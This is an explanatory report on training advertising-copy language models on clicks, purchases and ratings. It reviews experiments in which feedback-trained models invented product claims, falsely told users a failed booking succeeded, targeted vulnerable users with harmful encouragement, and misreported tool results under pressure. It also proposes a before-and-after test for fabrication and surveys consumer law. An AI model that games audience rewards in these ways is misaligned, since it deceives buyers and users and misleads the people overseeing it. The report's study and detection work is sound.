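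The differences shrank as the campaigns in a test became more alike. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance when objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement all matched. But only three tests in their sample qualified, and they had to search two years of records for 17 more. The versions of one ad in AdLlama's training data also share their settings, so their audiences may have differed less than the 22% suggests. But Multiple Text Optimization doesn't start with a random split, as those tests do, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 7 million labels reflect the audience.

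Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, object that such tests mix up the effect of an ad's content with the effect of the targeting algorithm. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, reply that the mixing is intentional and that advertisers want to know the combined effect, since the same algorithm will deliver the ad after the test. That's a fair answer for an advertiser choosing between two ads, but a poor one for someone training a reward model, which will apply what it learned about the words to other products and audiences. If the algorithm happens to show an exaggerated ad to especially trusting readers, the exaggeration will get credit for their clicks and purchases.

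### Alibaba's way of handling noisy clicks

In July 2025 a team mostly from Alibaba, the Chinese online retail company, published a method that addresses some of these problems (Chen, Ren and colleagues, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*). They had a language model write five candidate titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of titles that had done well before. For two weeks they tested the candidates against the human-written titles on 5% of the platform's traffic. Each candidate that beat the human title on CTR formed a preference pair with it, which produced 500,000 pairs.

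Chen and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the writing model itself, making the preferred text more likely and the other less likely, relative to a fixed reference copy. An early attempt with 50,000 pairs and ordinary DPO failed, as the model's titles beat the human ones for only 42.1% of products. Chen and colleagues blamed sparse data. A model trained on products with at most 100 page views (times shown) ordered 52.3% of well-measured test pairs correctly, compared with 54.9% when the training products had 101 to 500 views and 57.6% when they had more.

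Their remedy was to give each pair a weight:

weight = 2.5 × (CTR gap ÷ largest gap for that product) × confidence

To set the confidence, the researchers ran two copies of the experiment at the same time, with the same titles and the same amount of traffic. Confidence was 1 if the candidate beat the human title in both runs and 0.5 otherwise.

For the 64% pair, a second independent run raises accuracy to 76% when the two runs agree. Both runs give the right order 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64) and the wrong order 13% of the time. When they disagree, the pair is no better than a random guess, but the method still gives it half weight. A second run also cannot detect a difference in audience if the delivery system repeats it, although Chen and colleagues' early tests showed the titles to users with equal probability, which should limit that problem.

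In a new test on a million products, titles from a simple prompt got 9.8% fewer clicks than human ones. Titles from a model trained with ordinary DPO on the larger set of pairs got 3.5% more clicks than human ones, and titles from the full method got 4.8% more. Across the whole platform, the gain since late 2024 has been 1.11% in click-through rate and 1.02% in revenue per thousand impressions. These results, like those of Meta's trial, don't show what buyers thought of their purchases.

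The sample titles suggest that a click reward doesn't always push copy towards hype. For a child's cup, a losing candidate title promised "Safer, More Comfortable Drinking", while the trained model's title gave the volume and mentioned a dustproof lid. The model also learned to put verifiable details such as "304 Stainless" first. But its title for a heated knee massager begins "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a relieved customer, though the prompt had told the model not to invent endorsements.

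### What clicks and sales leave out

A purchase seems a better target than a click, because the buyer has seen the landing page and paid, but a reward based on purchases also counts sales made on a false description. *RELATE* (2026) includes conversion rate in its reward.

In an invented example, two texts advertise the same headphones. Each gets 100,000 impressions, and 4% of the people who click go on to buy. One text describes the headphones accurately, while the other overstates their quality by promising that they block out all noise. The overstated text attracts a few more people and disappoints some of them.

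| | Honest text | Overstated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTR | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Clicks | 3,100 | 3,300 |
| Purchases | 124 | 132 |
| Share returned | 5% | 20% |
| Purchases kept | about 118 | about 106 |

A model trained on either clicks or purchases would learn to write the overstated text. Only the last two rows show a problem, and their data take longer to collect. By the rule of thumb for sizing a pilot, detecting the difference in clicks would take about 125,000 impressions per text, while detecting the difference in purchases kept would take about 1.2 million. A developer who acts on the first clear result will therefore choose the overstated text.

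The return rate itself is less noisy because it excludes the random variation in who clicks and who buys. Even at 100,000 impressions, the gap between about 6 returns from 124 purchases and 26 from 132 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that can't collect enough data to train on purchases kept could still use the return rate as a warning sign.

The next table compares the possible signals. Its counts continue the example of the honest text, also assuming that a quarter of the people who keep the headphones buy from the shop again.

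| Signal | Events per 100,000 impressions | Impressions per text to detect a 5% change | Usual delay | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | 3,100 | 200,000 | Seconds | A promise that makes people curious |
| Purchase | 124 | 5.2 million | Minutes to weeks | A promise that still convinces after the landing page and the price |
| Purchase kept | 118 | 5.4 million | Weeks, until the return period ends | A product that the buyer doesn't think worth sending back |
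| Repeat custom | 29 | 22 million | Months | Satisfaction, but also habit or a lack of alternatives |

The later signals reflect the buyer's interests better, but they contain less information about the ad because good delivery service or a generous returns policy also affects them. Repeat purchases can't be used as a signal for things people buy only once. By the time the later results arrive, the product, price or season may also have changed. Lee and colleagues left purchases out of their results because purchase data is noisier than data on email opens and slower to arrive.

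Training on purchases kept doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. In the example, the overstated text loses only because a fifth of its buyers return the headphones. If fewer than about 11% returned them, it would also win on purchases kept.

### Claims that buyers can never check

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* before paying, and an *experience good* only by using it. They may never be able to judge a *credence good*, even after using it. Phillip Nelson introduced the first two classes in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the third in 1973.

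For advertising copy, sorting claims makes more sense than sorting goods, since one product can involve all three kinds. A shopper can check a television's screen size on the landing page and will find out at home whether the picture is clear in a bright room, but will probably never learn whether the factory paid its workers fairly.

Suppose an overstated text makes one of these kinds of false claims and again gets 3,300 clicks from 100,000 impressions. The honest text leads to 124 purchases, and buyers keep about 118 of them. All these numbers are invented.

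| False claim about | When the buyer finds out | Purchases | Share returned | Purchases kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen size | On the landing page, so only 3% of clickers buy | 99 | 5% | about 94 |
| Picture in a bright room | At home | 132 | 20% | about 106 |
| Factory wages | Never | 132 | 5% | about 125 |

Training on clicks rewards all three false claims. Training on purchases discourages the claim about screen size, and training on purchases that aren't returned also discourages the claim about the picture. Every one of these measures rewards the claim about wages. Counting repeat purchases wouldn't fix this, because a buyer who never learns the claim is false has no reason to go elsewhere. The same problem arises with health products. Someone who takes a joint supplement all winter and feels better in spring can't tell whether the supplement helped, and may well order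 more.

Adding a penalty for returns could make matters worse in one respect. It would discourage only the false claims that buyers discover, so training could push the model to exaggerate where nobody can check. No published experiment seems to have tested this on advertising copy. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some reason to take the risk seriously, because its persuading assistants often made claims that the catalogue could not confirm but rarely made claims that it contradicted.

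### What raters can and can't add

Raters who compare two texts can judge whether they are accurate, which clicks don't measure. Wang and colleagues had trained judges check generated ads against the advertiser's landing page and mark an ad as bad if it promised free shipping that the advertiser didn't offer. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes descriptions for search ads and has handled the main traffic since late May 2026. Its developers report that ad revenue rose by 0.74% and that the share of texts human evaluators put in the top grade for content quality rose by 7 percentage points.

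Ratings have weaknesses that clicks don't. Raters are paid to read, they may have no interest in the product, and a preference pair often rests on one person's opinion. They also predict the market poorly. In Ju and Aral's field trials, ratings of an ad's text were only weakly related to its click-through rate. A rater who sees two texts without any facts about the product has to judge them on how they sound, roughly as someone deciding whether to click does.

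*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly that can go. The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing both the customer and the rater. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer scored up to 1, depending on the price, for buying a product that met their requirement, −1 for buying one that didn't, and 0 for buying nothing.

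When the simulated customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their true score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K screens, when none did. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can shape that expectation. A click likewise reflects how good the ad made the product sound, before the reader could find out whether it was true.

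Liang and colleagues then simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the rater before asking for a rating. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the true score. Real people who tried the resulting assistants also did better with them. The experiments used a chat assistant and training ratings from language models, so they don't show how large the effect would be for ads.

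The method has an advantage over real returns because a simulation can reveal facts that buyers would never discover, such as what the factory paid, if someone has supplied them. Without those facts, a simulated buyer of the joint supplement knows no more than a real one.

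## Testing whether training for response has made the copy misleading

If a response signal rewards claims that buyers can't check, a model should make more of them after training. To test this, someone has to compare copy from before and after training with the facts about each product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, one of the few published attempts to do this for sales copy, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to win over simulated customers. Their abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Later experiments make the increase in deception believable, but the 14.0% figure comes from a difference of about three texts in a thousand.

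### How El and Zou trained and tested the models

The researchers took descriptions of electronics products from a collection of Amazon data, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and prompted them to write a one-paragraph sales pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

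For each training product, the model wrote two pitches, and twenty simulated customers compared them. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, each time with a different character's biography (Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, for example). Each customer read both pitches, wrote down some thoughts and had to buy one of the two. The customers never saw the original product description.

El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other pitch. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. The customers' comments can show which part of a pitch worked, while their choice shows only which pitch they preferred overall.

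The trained and untrained models then competed on the test products for the same kind of customers. El and Zou gave each pitch and its product description to a stronger model, GPT-4o, which flagged pitches it judged deceptive or unfair. They repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, for which they gave GPT-4o-mini only an age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home.

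| Model | Audience | Training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Characters | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama | Characters | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen | Characters | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
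| Qwen | Characters | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama | Demographic | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% | +10.7% |
| Llama | Demographic | Text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% | +46.7% |
| Qwen | Demographic | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% | +8.5% |
| Qwen | Demographic | Text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% | +6.0% |

One product was a case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. The untrained model wrote a pitch that didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote that the case had "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, that it had "soft and flexible silicone material". The case may well be silicone, as many are, but the product description doesn't mention silicone, so the model had no basis for the claim.

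### What the 6.3% and the 14.0% measure

The "increase in sales" is the 6.3 percentage points by which the 56.3% in the first row of the table exceeds an even split. Every simulated customer had to buy, so total sales couldn't rise, and the trained model could only take sales from its untrained rival.

The two numbers also come from different training methods. After rejection fine-tuning, which raised Llama's flagged rate by 5.7%, its win rate was 6.3 points above half. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, along with a gain of 5.9 points in contests. El and Zou kept the mismatched pair in the abstract on the website of ICML, a large machine learning conference. The abstract's election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The sales mismatch matters little for the argument, since the correct pair, 5.9% and 14.0%, is nearly the same.

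A bigger problem is the size of the underlying numbers. The flagged rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches per thousand. For Qwen, the much more dramatic 57.1% is a rise from about 9 flagged pitches to about 15. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of texts and averaged the results. Here are the three runs for Llama with text feedback, with the number of flagged pitches out of 1,024 in brackets:

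| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, before training | 1.76% (18) | 2.54% (26) | 2.54% (26) |
| Characters, after training | 2.73% (28) | 2.54% (26) | 2.54% (26) |
| Demographic, before training | 2.15% (22) | 2.34% (24) | 2.83% (29) |
| Demographic, after training | 3.22% (33) | 3.52% (36) | 4.00% (41) |

In two of the three runs with the character audience, the judge flagged the same number of pitches before and after training. The whole 14.0% comes from the first run, mostly because the judge flagged only 18 of the untrained model's pitches instead of 26. The judge's inconsistency was therefore larger than the effect.

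The rise with the demographic audience is clearer. The lowest count after training is higher than the highest count before it, so the judge's inconsistency can't explain the gap, though the choice of products still might. If we treat the two sets of pitches as independent samples, the gap of 1.14 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

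The rule of thumb for sizing a pilot also works here. Written with the rate before training (p₁) and the rate after it (p₂), it gives the number of texts needed from each model:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would require about 36,000 texts per model, 35 times as many as El and Zou had. Detecting a rise from 2.44% to 3.58% would require about 3,500.

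The table as a whole provides better evidence, because the flagged rate rose in all eight comparisons, from an average of 1.70% to 2.06%. If training had no effect, the chance of eight rises would be one in 256 for independent comparisons, but it could be as high as one in 16 here because each untrained rate appears in two comparisons. A small real increase seems more likely than none.

It's less clear that the models had to deceive to succeed. Qwen's largest relative increase in flagged pitches came with a win rate of 50.1%, which is practically no improvement. For the demographic audience, Qwen won 57.8% of its contests, but its flagged rate barely changed. Most of what made those pitches more popular must have been something the judge didn't object to.

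The design also does not show that the customers' preferences caused the rise, because any further training on a model's own output can change how it writes. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on pitches picked at random from the same pairs, which would have separated the effect of the customers' choices from the effect of further training.

The judge is another weak point. Its instructions are to decide whether the text would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" that is likely to be unfair or deceptive in commerce. Read literally, this covers advice to deceive, which a pitch with an invented claim about silicone doesn't contain. The judge also didn't have to list the claims in a pitch or compare them with the description, so it could easily miss a small invention.

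El and Zou compared the judge's answers with human labels on 20 sales pitches. The judge missed two of the ten misleading pitches and raised no false alarms on the ten clean ones. But ten pitches are too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would account for more than two-fifths of the 2.28% that the judge flagged.

### What people preferred

Simulated customers may prefer the way another language model writes, so El and Zou also asked people. They showed paid participants two descriptions for each of 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text 520 out of 925 times, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% in simulation.

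The paper gives a p-value of about 0.00016, which assumes that the 925 choices are independent. But the choices came from only 38 people, and there were about 19 for each product. If choices about the same product have a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed but modest value), the standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 2.8, and the p-value rises to roughly 0.02. The preference is probably real, but its match with the simulation is partly luck.

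This result makes it more plausible that simulated customers can teach a model to write text people like, but it is almost no evidence about deception. At a flagged rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading, too few to show whether people preferred them. The participants also bought nothing and, like the simulated customers, had no product to compare with the text.

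### Why an audience rewards what it cannot check

A simulated customer is choosing between two pitches for the watch case, and only one includes the claim that the case is soft silicone, which gives the customer an extra reason to buy. The customer can't look up the material and will never receive the case, so inventing an attractive detail can win a sale with no risk of losing one.

A little arithmetic shows how choices like this change a model. Suppose a share p of its pitches contain an invented detail. When a pitch with an invention meets one without, customers choose the invented one with probability w. The share of inventions among the winning pitches is then

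p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches contain an invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If p is 2% and w is 75%, inventions appear in about 3% of the winners. Even if customers always chose the invention, the share would stay below 4%. El and Zou trained on one round of such choices, so any rise should be small even if customers strongly preferred the inventions.

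Repeating the selection changes this. Suppose the model learns to match the winners exactly, writes new pairs, and goes through the same selection again. With w still at 75%, inventions would appear in 14% of pitches after five rounds and 62% after ten. If w were 25%, because readers caught inventions and disliked them, the first round would cut the share from 2% to 1%. The result depends on whether the audience can recognise an invention when choosing between pitches.

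Real shoppers can sometimes tell when a claim is false. Someone who already owns the watch may know what its case is made of, and a buyer who was promised another material will notice when a hard plastic case arrives. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information, which could reduce the effect. The size of the reduction depends on the claim and on how carefully readers check it.

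Readers may not check a claim carefully even when they have the source. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Training the model on a reward that imitated human judgments led people to approve more of its answers, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. A person scrolling past an ad has far less time and usually no source to consult.

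*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which simulated users had no way to check what an assistant told them. The assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down. After training on their ratings, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

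Williams and colleagues also trained a model on therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while answering almost everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. A team that tests ad copy with one neutral request could miss similar targeting, such as a model exaggerating only when the request describes an anxious or inexperienced audience.

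### What happens under stronger training

The 2024 experiments trained models on ratings. In 2025, Liang and colleagues used simulated shoppers, who rewarded an assistant for false product claims until the shoppers learned how their purchases had turned out. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase in made-up claims so far. The researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded a model almost entirely for how far it moved a listener's belief.

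In their main setting, the model plays the prosecutor in one of the cases tried at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. It receives a complete list of the evidence and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, that the defendant is guilty. Any witness, object or document in its argument that isn't on the list is therefore invented.

When facing a sceptical juror, the models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The juror's belief in guilt started at 10%. The 8-billion-parameter model raised it by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after. In one case the trained prosecutor invented surveillance video from a pub, although the prompt had told the model to be honest about what it presented.

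The same models also invented substantially more claims in a sales task they had not been trained on. They tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, using up to five features such as a garage or a quiet street. The number of invented claims more than doubled for the larger model.

These numbers are probably too high for advertising, because the juror's instructions say that any evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". People don't read ads that way, and a human juror would have wondered about the video. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an audience believes every factual claim, which is close to the worst case. Across 8,800 arguments, the tactics most closely associated with a larger change in belief included logical argument as well as misrepresentation and false information, so a reward based on belief alone reinforces whichever of them the model finds first.

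Weaker training can leave a model almost unchanged. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a deception rate of 21% before training and 23% to 25% after fine-tuning that favoured the business. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning made no statistically clear difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work with real listeners, rewarding persuasion reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. The increase seems to depend on how hard developers train the model and how much the audience will believe, so a team can't take a figure for its own system from any of these papers.

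Simulated customers can also bias a test because they are more receptive to a sale than real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen showed a simulated customer the same conversation up to some point and compared its next message with the real one. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked "How much?" Among people who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones.

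Telling the simulated customer that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but then it resisted too much in conversations where the real person went on to buy. The evidence comes from one service, and a language model classified the messages. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a copywriting model trained on simulated shoppers will be rewarded too much for pressuring them. That possibility is a reason to repeat the test below after any training on real clicks, rather than assume that a result from simulation carries over.

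### A before-and-after test

A team can run this test without showing any ads to the public. The team needs the versions of the writing model from before and after response training, and a *product record* for each test product, which is a file of verified facts and evidence about it.

1. **Train a control model.** Start from the same model and use the same pairs of texts, but choose the "winner" of each pair by coin toss. Match everything else, including the number of training steps. Repeat both kinds of training several times with different random seeds, because a single run may be a fluke. One of El and Zou's runs took only one to two hours on one graphics processor, so for small models this costs little.

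2. **Choose products the models haven't seen.** Include some with very short records, where the temptation to fill gaps is greatest, and some with qualities that buyers can't judge, such as supplements. Decide before looking at any results how large a rise would stop the release.

3. **Write the same ads with each model.** Use the requests that real advertisers send, including any description of the audience. Then repeat each request with one added line of commercial pressure, such as "this ad has to beat last month's click-through rate". Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, compared 1,532 neutral tasks with versions that differed only in an added pressure or temptation. Deception rose in all nine models they tested. GPT 5.6-Sol misreported the results of its software tools in 2.2% of neutral tasks and 36.8% of the altered ones. None of the tasks involved advertising, but a test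 with only neutral requests would have made that model look safe.

4. **Check claim by claim.** Shuffle the texts so that nobody, including the judge model, knows which model wrote them. For each text, have the judge list the factual claims and mark each as supported by the record, contradicted by it, or absent from it. In the television example, "unbeatable price" counts as supported only if the record contains a price comparison. Wei and colleagues found that a judge couldn't reliably spot fabrication when they simply asked about it, so they had it extract the claims and compare them with the numbered evidence.

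5. **Check the judge.** Run it at least twice on the same texts. Have people review a sample of what it flagged and a larger sample of what it passed. If they find no false alarms among 300 clean texts, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Don't use the trained writing model as the judge. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse at recognising invented claims as training went on.

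6. **Compare the models product by product.** Report the share of texts with at least one unsupported claim, the number of such claims per text, and the total number of claims. Show separately the claims that a buyer could check on the landing page, only after delivery, or never. A drop in the first group can hide a rise in the last. Also have people read some of the texts with no unsupported claims, because the booking assistant switched to steering users once its false statements no longer paid.

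The number of texts depends on the measure. These figures use the formula above and treat the texts as independent:

| Share of texts flagged before training | After training | Texts needed from each model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.28% | 2.60% | 36,000 |
| 0.91% | 1.43% | 6,700 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |

Counting unsupported claims usually requires fewer texts than flagging whole texts. If a strict check finds 0.5 unsupported claims per text before training and 0.57 after, and the claims are scattered at random among the texts, 1,700 texts from each model are enough to detect this 14% relative rise. Detecting the same relative rise in the share of flagged texts, from a base of 2.28%, would take 36,000. In practice, unsupported claims cluster in certain texts, so a team should plan for more than 1,700.

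Using the same products for every model can also reduce the number needed, but only if products that elicit misleading copy from one model tend to elicit it from the others. Suppose the copy for 0.82% of products is newly flagged after training, while the copy for 0.50% is no longer flagged. The net rise is 0.32 points, as in El and Zou's result, but the test would need about 10,000 products to detect it instead of 36,000.

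"No significant difference" doesn't mean the copy is as honest as before. El and Zou's character-audience result for Llama is compatible with anything from a fall of 1.0 percentage point to a rise of 1.7. A team that wants to rule out a rise of more than one point from a base of 2.3% needs about 3,500 texts from each model. It should release the trained model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below one point.

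If unsupported claims rise in the response-trained model and stay level in the control, the audience's choices are the likely cause, and the team has to change the reward. If they rise equally in both, the cause is the training data or the training itself, and a different reward won't fix it.

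## What consumer law requires of a claim, and who answers for it

The before-and-after test counts a claim as unsupported when nothing in the product record supports it. Consumer law also requires advertisers to have evidence, but the evidence must support what readers take the ad to mean, which can go beyond the words the model wrote. The main American, European and British rules on misleading advertising apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A few newer laws mention AI, but most of them deal with labels and don't cover ordinary advertising copy.

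### What makes an ad deceptive in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In the *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) requires three elements:

1. The ad contains a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency doesn't have to find anyone who actually believed it.
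2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The seller's intentions aren't on the list, so an advertiser can't defend a false line by explaining that a model invented it.

For the second element, the FTC looks at the *net impression*, which is what a reasonable consumer understands from the whole ad, including what it only implies. Several true sentences can together create a false impression. An accurate explanation further down may not correct a false headline, because some people read only the headline. If reasonable people could understand an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But sellers don't have to guard against every misreading. The statement quotes an earlier decision about "Danish pastry", a name sellers may use for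 pastry made in America even if a few buyers think it all comes from Denmark.

When an ad targets a particular group, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. People with a terminal illness may believe exaggerated claims about a cure that others would dismiss. A copywriting tool that accepts a description of the audience therefore can't approve a line once and reuse it for every audience.

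An accurate landing page doesn't necessarily make a deceptive ad lawful. According to the FTC, a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. The earlier ad with a false screen size could therefore be unlawful even if every shopper learned the correct size from the landing page and nobody bought the television.

Materiality is often easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works. Click data could add to the evidence. If a provider's own randomised trial shows that the word "official" makes more people click, the provider will have trouble arguing that the word didn't affect anyone's conduct.

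The agency is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie about them. The joint supplement is a more natural target, since buyers can't tell whether it works.

### Evidence before the ad runs

An ad can break American law even if nobody proves it false. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers and advertising agencies to have evidence, called *substantiation*, that gives them a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that readers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none.

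How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A bookstore that advertises late opening on Saturdays needs only its own timetable, while a seller who promises that a supplement relieves joint pain needs scientific evidence. If an ad claims a particular level of support, as in "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the advertiser needs at least that level of support. Advertisers also need evidence for what an ad reasonably implies, even if they didn't mean to imply it.

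This is awkward for anyone using a language model. Suppose a seller approves the line about a soft silicone watch case that El and Zou's model made up, and the case turns out to be silicone. Running the ad was still a violation, because the seller had no basis for the claim at the time.

The FTC probably wouldn't bring a complaint against this seller. In its statement, the agency calls a complaint "often inappropriate" when later evidence proves the claim true. Later evidence can also confirm that the original evidence was good enough, or lead the agency to impose a narrower order, but it can't replace evidence that the seller never had. A model may have learned the right answer in pretraining, but that doesn't help the seller, because the advertiser must possess the evidence and rely on it.

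### Praise that needs no evidence

*Puffery* is vague praise that no reasonable consumer takes as a factual claim. The FTC generally doesn't pursue it, or subjective claims about taste, feel or appearance. Opinions are safe only if someone honestly holds them, and a model may write "our staff's favourite headphones" without any information about whether the staff have a favourite.

There is no list of safe words. The seller of a television aerial once argued that calling it an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, encouraged people to believe the aerial was better than others.

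Here is how American law would probably treat some lines from the earlier examples. These are judgments, not rulings.

| Line | Probable treatment | What the advertiser should hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Get your dream LED TV" | Puffery | Nothing |
| "at an unbeatable price" | Borderline, but many shoppers will read it as a comparison with other shops | Current prices at competing shops |
| "save big" | A claim that the price is lower than some other price | Proof that the other price was genuine |
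| "soft and flexible silicone material" | Objective claim | The manufacturer's specification |
| Headphones that block out all noise | Objective claim about performance | Test results, which the word "all" makes very hard to supply |
| "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!" | Objective claim, and possibly a customer's testimonial | Evidence that the wrap works, and a real customer with this experience |

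### How European and British law differ

The EU's main law on misleading consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states enforce through their own laws. Under Article 6, an ad is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every fact in it is correct. Under Article 7, an ad is also misleading if it omits or hides important information that the average consumer needs, with some allowance for limited space. In both cases, the ad must also be likely to cause the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken.

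Under EU consumer law, a claim can affect a consumer's "transactional decision" without leading to a purchase. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned an Italian supermarket promotion for a laptop that a shopper couldn't find in the store. The EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. By the same reasoning, an ad that gets a click through a false statement could break the rules even if nobody buys anything.

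The directive allows obvious exaggeration. It does not generally require traders to hold evidence before publishing, but courts and authorities can demand proof of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. A 2024 amendment, which applies from September 27, 2026, bans general environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance.

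The EU's AI Act also bans some forms of manipulation, but few ads will come close to meeting its conditions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the Act's preamble, common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

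An ad that talks someone into an overpriced television therefore falls under the 2005 directive, but one that persuades people with diabetes to replace their insulin with a supplement might reach the AI Act's threshold.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had carried the EU directive into British law. Its rules on unfair practices took effect on April 6, 2025, and keep much the same tests for misleading actions and omissions. Enforcement changed more, because the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a business has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

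The British advertising industry also has a code, which is closer to the American approach. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, though the code allows puffery that doesn't materially mislead. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can tell advertisers to withdraw or change an ad and can refer those who refuse to a public enforcer, but it can't impose fines.

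### Customers who never existed

A language model can easily write a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist. The FTC has a separate rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect on October 21, 2024, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), a business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also may not buy such a review, or spread such a testimonial about something it sells, if it knew or should have known of the misrepresentation.

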